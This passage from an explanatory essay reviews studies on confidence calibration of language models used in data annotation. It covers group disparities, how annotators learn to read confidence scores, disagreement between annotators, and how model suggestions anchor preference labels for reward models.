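In Wang and colleagues' study, stated confidence and agreement across samples were both poorly calibrated. The expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence ranged from 0.34 to 0.54 across eight models. Agreement, tested on a smaller set of texts, was worse for seven of the eight. High agreement can be misleading because a model can give the same wrong rating every time. Scores might be better for sorting tweets, since choosing one of four labels is easier than placing a text within a few points on a 100-point scale.

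With open models, a third option is to read the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer. This lowered the ECE to between 0.18 and 0.23 for the four open models that Wang and colleagues tested. When they instead asked the same models whether the rating was correct and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False", the ECE was between 0.36 and 0.69.

Preference training, in which developers train a chatbot towards answers that people prefer, complicates the choice. Most chatbots go through it, and people may prefer a confident tone to an accurate one. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites earlier work in which the stated confidence of such models was better calibrated than their word probabilities, though still too high. Wang and colleagues found the opposite in the open models they tested. Neither result isolates the effect of preference training,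 which would require testing the same model before and after it. The safest course is to compare the available scores on the project's own items.

Bad calibration can affect the conclusions researchers draw from the data. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to label about 4,000 sentences from meetings of the committee that sets American interest rates, then estimated how strongly the committee's stance followed inflation. The estimated effect was 0.086 with human labels, 0.048 with all of the model's labels, and 0.026 with only the model's labels that had confidence above 90 out of 100.

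Keeping only the most confident labels moved the estimate further from the truth, although it was meant to improve the data. Some of the added error may come from losing sentences rather than from wrong labels. The team didn't rule this out by repeating the analysis with human labels on the same confident sentences. The estimates also rest on only 37 documents. Still, a project that discards its uncertain items risks making its own estimates less accurate.

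### When the data change

Checking a threshold once isn't enough if later items differ from the ones in the check. For example, the model in the German tweet study did far better on the tweets used to build it than on new ones. A project that chose its threshold on those earlier tweets would have expected almost no mistakes.

A model can also become badly calibrated in the middle of a project. If the debate shifts from masks to vaccines, the model may keep giving high scores because the tweets contain familiar words. A fixed threshold will then let through more errors. A quota won't detect the change either, because it ranks the new tweets only against one another.

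Falling confidence scores can serve as a warning, but overconfident mistakes don't lower the scores, so the project has to keep checking a random sample of items where the model is confident against expert labels. In a sample of 100, about 5 suggestions would be wrong if the model's accuracy were still 95%, and about 20 if it had fallen to 80%. Sampling error would rarely be large enough to confuse the two.

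Without such a check, the policies differ in how likely anyone is to notice the problem. Annotators see the new mistakes under the confident-only policy and may complain about them, but nobody sees them under the assignment policy. Under the uncertain-only policy, people label the confident items unaided, so a project can compare their labels with the hidden suggestions and track how the model's agreement with people changes each week, without collecting extra labels.

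### Groups for whom the average is wrong

A model can be well calibrated overall and badly calibrated for a particular group. Suppose that 80 of the 800 confident tweets are sarcastic, and the model is right on only half of them but on all of the other 720. Its accuracy on the confident items is still 95%, so an overall check finds nothing wrong. These are the results for the 80 sarcastic tweets if annotators are right on 92% of them alone and *g* and *d* are both 0.4:

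| Policy | Correct labels on 80 sarcastic tweets |
|---|---|
| Uncertain-only | 74 |
| Confident-only | 60 |
| Assignment | 40 |

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that models make such mistakes. They chose five datasets in which a misleading clue usually accompanies the right answer. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It will then tend to miss patients with fluid but no tube, who may still need treatment.

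In every dataset, overall accuracy rose as the models abstained on more of their uncertain items. But on photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy for the worst-off group fell, because the more confident the model was about people in that group, the more likely it was to be wrong. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the items raised accuracy for every group, from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% for the next.

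The team also compared each model with an imaginary one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them across groups without favouring any. The real models did considerably worse for the worst-off group. The problem largely disappeared when the team trained models to be about equally accurate for every group from the start, but this requires knowing each training item's group.

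Later work has not found a score that solves the problem. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested models that match photographs to written descriptions. On photographs of birds, they set one threshold so that each model would answer about 80% of the time. When they measured confidence as the gap between the scores of the model's top two labels, the answer rate for the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate. Using only the top label's score reduced this gap in answer rates to 4 to 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On a second dataset, with 60 kinds of objects in six kinds of surroundings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst surroundings by 5 to 7 points.

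Setting an error limit for each group also has a drawback. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) controls errors this way, but notes that a group on which the model often errs will still get fewer answers. That isn't necessarily bad in annotation, because under the confident-only policy people would more often label texts from such a group without a suggestion, which may be the best approach. The uncertain-only policy would instead show suggestions most often for the group on which the model is weakest.

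Unequal treatment matters more when the labels are used to make decisions about people. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines British law on models that help officials decide on loans or predict reoffending. It compares hiding uncertain predictions with showing them beside a yellow warning. If a lender has less data on some groups, hiding predictions gives those applicants a slower process that depends more on the individual loan officer, even when their finances are similar to other applicants'. The paper argues that a warning is easier to defend in law because officials still see the prediction, but it doesn't claim that the warning leads to better decisions.

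### When annotators see the score

If a project uses the model's confidence to decide which suggestions to show but hides the score, miscalibration affects which items come with a suggestion. If annotators also see the score, miscalibration also affects how much they trust each suggestion, and the two errors can go in different directions.

In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021), Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues had 54 online workers sort messages to a phone company into 21 categories. Some worked alone. Others saw the model's five most likely labels, with bars showing their probabilities, and could click to see the rest. A weak model, built from 21 labelled examples, was right 44% of the time, and a stronger one, built from 221, was right 59% of the time. The weak model's scores were more extreme, whether it was right or wrong.

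People were right on 79% of the messages with the weak model, 78% with the strong model and 72% without help. The one-point difference could easily be due to chance, but it is surprising that a much better model didn't help more. When the suggestion was wrong, people followed the weak model 11% of the time and the strong one 26%. Desmond and colleagues suggest that people learned to distrust the weak model because it made confident, obvious mistakes, while the strong model's more sensible scores made its errors easier to believe.

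That may be right, but the strong model probably failed on harder messages, which people might have got wrong in the same way without help. The study can't separate the two explanations because it doesn't account for what people would have chosen unaided on each model's errors. The short list may also explain much of the benefit. With the weak model, it contained the right label 86% of the time, so people could gain from it even when the top suggestion was wrong. Given these other possible explanations, the result isn't a reason to prefer extreme scores.

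A more controlled experiment shows what people can learn about a model's confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence. Participants had to judge whether the AI was right. The numbers of dots were in fact equal, so only the confidence could help. After each of the 50 rounds, people learned whether they had judged correctly. The AI was "right" half the time in all four groups:

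| The AI's confidence | Correct judgments, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgments, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for scores that were consistently too high or too low. But in the reversed group, 44% still did poorly near the end, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

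Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the chance of being right that a person reads into it, then

log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. Both change after each round by an amount that depends on how wrong the person's expectation was. At a stated confidence of 50%, the logarithm of *c*/(1 − *c*) is 0, so only *b* matters. At the start, people took 50% to mean about 65%. By the end, those with the overconfident AI had a *b* of −1.9, so they took 50% to mean about 13%.

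In effect, participants recalibrated the scores themselves, which they could do because they were given the right answers, which statistical recalibration also needs. Annotators rarely get immediate feedback. The scores were also unusually informative, since someone who used them perfectly could have been right 97% of the time, and participants had no evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's. A project could imitate the experiment by starting annotators on 50 items with known answers. Under the confident-only policy, those items would contain two or three wrong suggestions if the model were 95% accurate, but about ten if it were 80% accurate, so annotators would have a fair chance of noticing serious overconfidence.

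What annotators learn from practice applies only to the scores they practised on. If the project recalibrates the display or replaces the model, annotators who have learned to read 90% as 70% may keep doing so even when 90% is accurate. They would need new practice items each time the scores change.

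## Items on which annotators reasonably disagree

Counting correct labels, as in the batch of 1,000 items, assumes that every item has a correct label. But in many annotation tasks, people judge which of two chatbot answers is better or whether a comment is offensive, and careful people can disagree. The benefit gate can't score suggestions on such items, because scoring requires a correct answer. The other policies can still run, but they may change what the labels mean.

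### Two reasons for a model to be uncertain

A model may be uncertain whether a tweet is offensive because the tweet contains a slang word that wasn't in the model's training data. Everyone who knows the word might agree that it is an insult. The model may also be uncertain about a joke mocking a politician because only half of readers find it offensive.

*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibration, explains the usual terms for two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of knowledge and should shrink as a model sees more data. *Aleatoric uncertainty* would remain even for someone who knew how often people choose each label.

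A single confidence score can't separate the two. Suppose the model thinks that either everyone would call the slang tweet offensive or nobody would, with equal chances, and knows that people are evenly split on the joke. In both cases, it gives a 50% chance that the next annotator will say "offensive". Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, writes the total uncertainty as a sum:

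H(*m*) = E[H(*p*)] + I(*y*; *p*).

Here *p* is the unknown share of annotators who would choose each label, *m* is the model's average estimate of those shares, and *y* is the next annotator's label. H is entropy, which is 0 bits when the label is certain and 1 bit for an even split between two labels. The first term on the right is the expected disagreement among annotators, and the second is how much one more label would reveal about *p*.

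The two terms are 0 and 1 for the slang tweet and 1 and 0 for the joke. Both items total 1 bit, so a gate that uses only the total treats them alike. But one annotator's answer would resolve the model's uncertainty about the tweet and leave its uncertainty about the joke unchanged.

*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) found the same problem with photographs of faces. The model was uncertain about both ambiguous expressions and images unlike the training data, so a single threshold didn't separate them. Using two scores helped, but the separation wasn't clean. The score for disagreement correlated at 0.66 with how much people disagreed, but the score for images unlike the training data also correlated with it, at 0.59.

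Lail tried the two-part approach on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra predicted how those labels were distributed. Buying more labels for the 10% of items where the model's ignorance seemed greatest removed 83% more error than buying them where total uncertainty was greatest. But choosing the items with the fewest labels so far worked about as well, so the result is weak evidence that the method can detect a model's ignorance.

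### What a suggestion does to a 55/45 split

The objection to showing suggestions only on uncertain items is that independent human answers carry the most information there. The next answer is easy to predict if 95% of people would choose the same label, but each answer is more informative if people are nearly evenly split, and almost half of them would disagree with a suggestion.

Suppose 100 people compare two chatbot answers. Without a suggestion, 55 would prefer A and 45 would prefer B. If the model suggests A and 40% of the 45 adopt the suggestion, 18 people switch and the split becomes 73/27.

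Developers use such comparisons to train a *reward model*, which scores answers and whose scores they then use to train a chatbot. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the chance that someone prefers A depends only on the difference between the two scores, *r*. A reward model that fits the data perfectly would learn

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = log(share preferring A / share preferring B).

| | Share choosing A | Difference in scores | Chance that a majority of three chooses A | Chance that two annotators agree |
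|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 55% | 0.20 | 57% | 51% |
| Model suggests A | 73% | 0.99 | 82% | 61% |
| Model suggests B | 33% | −0.71 | 25% | 56% |

A reward model trained on the unaided labels learns that A is slightly better, while one trained on labels influenced by a suggestion of A learns that A is much better, with a difference in scores five times as large. If the suggestion had been B and 40% of A's supporters had switched, the reward model would learn that B is better. A model that rates A and B almost equally could easily suggest either.

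Agreement between annotators rises in both cases, so the project team might think the data had improved. If the suggestions also tend to favour longer answers, the errors won't cancel out across pairs, and the reward model will learn to overvalue length.

Once a project knows that people are split 55/45 on an item, more labels add little, so Lail advises against spending experts' time on items where the disagreement is genuine. But a project first has to learn the split, and labels influenced by a suggestion would give it the wrong figure.

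### Models can be confident where people are split

The objection also assumes that the model's confidence falls when people disagree. Yadav (2026) tested this in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, using a cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments. For each comment, the dataset gives the share of people who called it toxic. The model's uncertainty was essentially unrelated to how divided people were (a correlation of −0.04). The model gave one sarcastic comment about women a 96% chance of being toxic, but only 40% of people called it toxic.

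The dataset deliberately included many disputed comments. The cheap model's ordinary confidence identified the most disputed ones with an AUROC of 0.46. Asking the model six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was a threat or an insult, and measuring how uncertain its answers were raised the AUROC to 0.75. Google's specialised toxicity classifier and the strongest language models didn't need this extra step.

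Reward models have a similar weakness. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two collections of about 10,000 and 12,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with three to five annotators per pair. Annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. Standard reward models were about as decisive on these pairs as on pairs that annotators agreed on. Using small score differences to find strongly divided pairs gave an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance.

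Each policy's effect on a contested item therefore depends on the model. With a model like the one Yadav tested, the uncertain-only policy would leave many contested comments without suggestions. The confident-only policy would show annotators a confident answer on those comments, and the assignment policy would leave them with no human label. The objection to the uncertain-only policy is strongest when the model is less confident on items where people disagree.

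### Suggestions on a subjective task

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* measured how far suggestions can shift labels on a task like this. The researchers used 200 quotes from small-group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic. Community workers had written 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism", and a quote could have more than one. In a preliminary exercise, crowd workers reached only low to medium agreement.

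In the main experiment, five people labelled each quote in every condition. One group worked unaided, while the others saw GPT-4's labels as a plain list, as a list marked as AI-generated, or already highlighted in the form. The team repeated parts of the experiment with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and with conversations from Boston. In total, 410 people produced more than 7,000 annotations.

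Annotators mostly took GPT-4's suggestions. A label counted as accepted if at least three of five people chose it. Unaided groups accepted 40% of the labels GPT-4 proposed, while groups that saw its suggestions accepted 81 to 87%. Groups chose GPT-4's label unanimously 8% of the time when unaided and 38% of the time when the labels were already highlighted.

The suggestions didn't save time. People spent an average of 54 seconds on a New York quote without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's labels. The groups with suggestions also had to rate their helpfulness, which may explain the extra time. These groups felt more confident and said they understood the task better, but failed the comprehension checks about as often as the unaided group.

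The team then evaluated the models against the labels using the F1 score, which is high only when a model finds most of the right labels and adds few wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44 against labels from people working unaided, but each scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its own suggestions. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons, so the scores rose because the labels counted as correct were closer to the models' suggestions.

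The suggestions would also have changed a researcher's conclusions about vaccination. Without help, annotators applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes, making it the least common personal motive. With GPT-4's list, they applied it to 19, and it tied for second most common.

Some of this shift may be an improvement. An annotator choosing among 20 labels can easily overlook one, and a list of suggestions may remind her of a label she would accept on reflection. The experiment can't separate such reminders from anchoring, because it has no independent set of correct labels. The higher F1 scores are misleading either way, since each model's suggestions influenced the labels used to score it.

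The experiment didn't limit suggestions to items where GPT-4 was uncertain, so it doesn't show whether they had more influence on those items. The researchers think that showing the model's confidence or alternative labels might reduce their influence. But the fact-checking studies give little reason to expect much from a confidence score, and seeing two candidate answers didn't prevent anchoring in the test with GPT-5-mini.

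### Suggestions that people edited

A small pilot study, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026), found a milder effect. Eighteen university volunteers divided surveillance-style videos into events, named each event and marked it as normal or abnormal. Each volunteer labelled five videos from scratch and five with a model's suggested events already in place. Six people worked on each of the 30 videos, for a total of 180 sessions.

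Suggestions cut the average time from 190 to 146 seconds. They also raised agreement between annotators from 0.62 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Most of this gain came from closer agreement on when events started and ended. The spread in people's start times for the same event fell by 27%, and the spread in end times fell by 42%. The variety of event names, measured by entropy, hardly changed (1.18 without suggestions and 1.17 with them). The entropy of the normal or abnormal label fell slightly, from 0.64 to 0.60.

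The volunteers left only 24% of the suggested events unchanged and reversed the normal or abnormal label on 32%. This rules out mindless acceptance, but Gutiérrez and colleagues note that people can edit a suggestion and still be anchored by its overall structure.

Labels made with and without suggestions also matched the human consensus about equally well. An earlier version of the paper, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), took this as evidence that suggestions "do not distort user judgment". The evidence is weak because the consensus for each video pooled all six people's labels, including those from people who had seen the suggestions. Any effect the suggestions had on those people's labels would also have influenced the consensus. With an average of three people per condition on each video, the study could also easily have missed the loss of a minority view.

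The results still suggest a useful compromise, though neither study tested it. A project could suggest an event's start and end times but leave the annotator to decide whether the event is abnormal. Marking when an event begins is slow, and few people hold strong views about it.

### Disagreement that comes from mistakes

Supporters of suggestions can reply that some disagreement comes from careless reading, and that preserving it only adds noise. Suppose that 15 of the 45 people who chose B had misread the question and would otherwise have chosen A. Without their mistakes, the split would have been 70/30, which is closer to the 73/27 that results from suggesting A than to the unaided 55/45.

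This is a fair point, but it holds only if the model suggested A. The suggestion also doesn't target the people who made a mistake. If everyone who chose B is equally easy to sway, the 18 who switch will include about 6 who misread the question and 12 who really preferred B.

Zhang and colleagues tried to find out why annotators disagreed about chatbot answers. They sorted samples of divided pairs by likely cause, and a pair could have several:

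| Likely cause | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answers | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, the question was whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long. Annotators could reasonably prefer either answer, because people want different amounts of detail. The team concludes that most disagreements reflect individual taste. But its members inferred the causes from the pairs without asking the annotators, and they agreed only moderately with one another about what the causes were.

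*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) draws on a dataset of hateful and offensive posts in which annotators had highlighted the words behind their decisions. In 73% of cases where two people chose different labels, the words they highlighted overlapped substantially, and people who disagreed had no less overlap than people who agreed. Those who disagreed had apparently noticed the same words but drawn the line between offensive and hateful in different places, and closer reading wouldn't remove that kind of disagreement.

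A project can check whether annotators' preferences are stable by asking the same people again a few weeks later. If those who preferred B mostly choose B again, they probably hold a stable view. If their second answers split 55/45 like everyone else's, their first answers were probably chance. A single answer from each person isn't enough to tell, as Lail points out. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) also recommends recording how reliable and confident each annotator is, separately from how much annotators disagree.

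*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) measures how much better a model predicts people's labels when it has a description of their values. Any improvement reflects differences in values, and the remaining uncertainty counts as random variation. All these checks work best with answers people gave before seeing a suggestion.

### Ways to keep independent answers

As in Noti and Chen's experiment, the project could ask annotators for an unaided answer on each uncertain item, then show the suggestion and ask for a final answer. Recording both answers would preserve the original disagreement and show who changed their mind, but this saves no time, and first answers may still drift towards the model's.

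Showing annotators evidence without a verdict could correct their mistakes without influencing their judgments of taste. If one chatbot answer contains a false date, the interface could show a page with the right one and let the annotator decide how much the error matters. The project would have to check both answers equally, since listing faults in only one would amount to a suggestion.

A third option is to have several unaided annotators label each contested item. Five people aren't enough to measure the split on a single item. If the true split is 55/45, the share choosing A among five people has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish that split from 73/27. With 20 people, the standard error is about 11 points. Five per item may still be enough to train a reward model, because the model learns from patterns across many pairs.

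Collecting five unaided labels on each of the batch's 200 uncertain items would take 10,000 seconds, the same time as labelling all 1,000 items once. Under the assignment policy, this would account for all of the project's labelling time, but only if the contested items were among those 200.

Contested items are hard to find when they don't show up in a model's ordinary confidence scores. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Their best models identified pairs of answers that strongly divided annotators with an AUROC of 0.62 in one collection and 0.65 in the other. These models did better than standard reward models but would still miss many contested pairs.

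### Dividing preference comparisons between people and models

Recent work on preference data has mostly tried to reduce the number of comparisons people have to make. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose between the answers in every pair, then trained a reward model on its choices. GPT-4o was more likely to be wrong where the reward model scored its choice only slightly higher than the other answer, or lower. The method sends some of those pairs to people, retrains the reward model and repeats.

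Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the pairs in a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, and from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7% of a dataset of summaries. The method assigns some items to people but shows them no suggestions. The team simulated the human step with labels from existing datasets, so the results can't show how annotators would respond to seeing suggestions only on uncertain items.

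The team also altered the human labels before using them as the right answers. It trained a reward model on all of them, then reversed the labels this model scored as wrong, which were 25% of the first dataset and 20% of the second. Against a common baseline, chatbots trained on the altered labels won 55.7% of comparisons on the first dataset, up from 51.0% with the original labels, and 60.2% on the second, up from 59.4%.

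The gain on the first dataset suggests that many of the reversed labels were mistakes. But a reward model that has learned the majority's taste will also give a low score to an honest minority preference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the comparisons and was instructed to favour concise answers, so the win rates don't show how many real preferences the team reversed.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, combined human and machine labels, starting from 40 million pairs. For the pairs that people labelled, a language model first described the task, how controversial it was and what the user probably wanted, and wrote a guideline for judging the answers. Annotators could use search engines and other language models, but the rules prohibited relying entirely on a model. The rules varied with the type of task and how objective and controversial it was, not with a model's confidence.

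This help could still anchor annotators, even though it doesn't name the better answer. For example, if the guideline for the necklace question recommended a brief reply, most annotators would know which answer to pick.

To measure how a confidence gate affects preference labels, a project could randomly show or hide the suggestion on uncertain pairs and record how often annotators choose the answer the model would suggest. If showing suggestions raised that rate from 55% to 73%, about 110 independent labels in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the shift. The test wouldn't require knowing which answers are correct.
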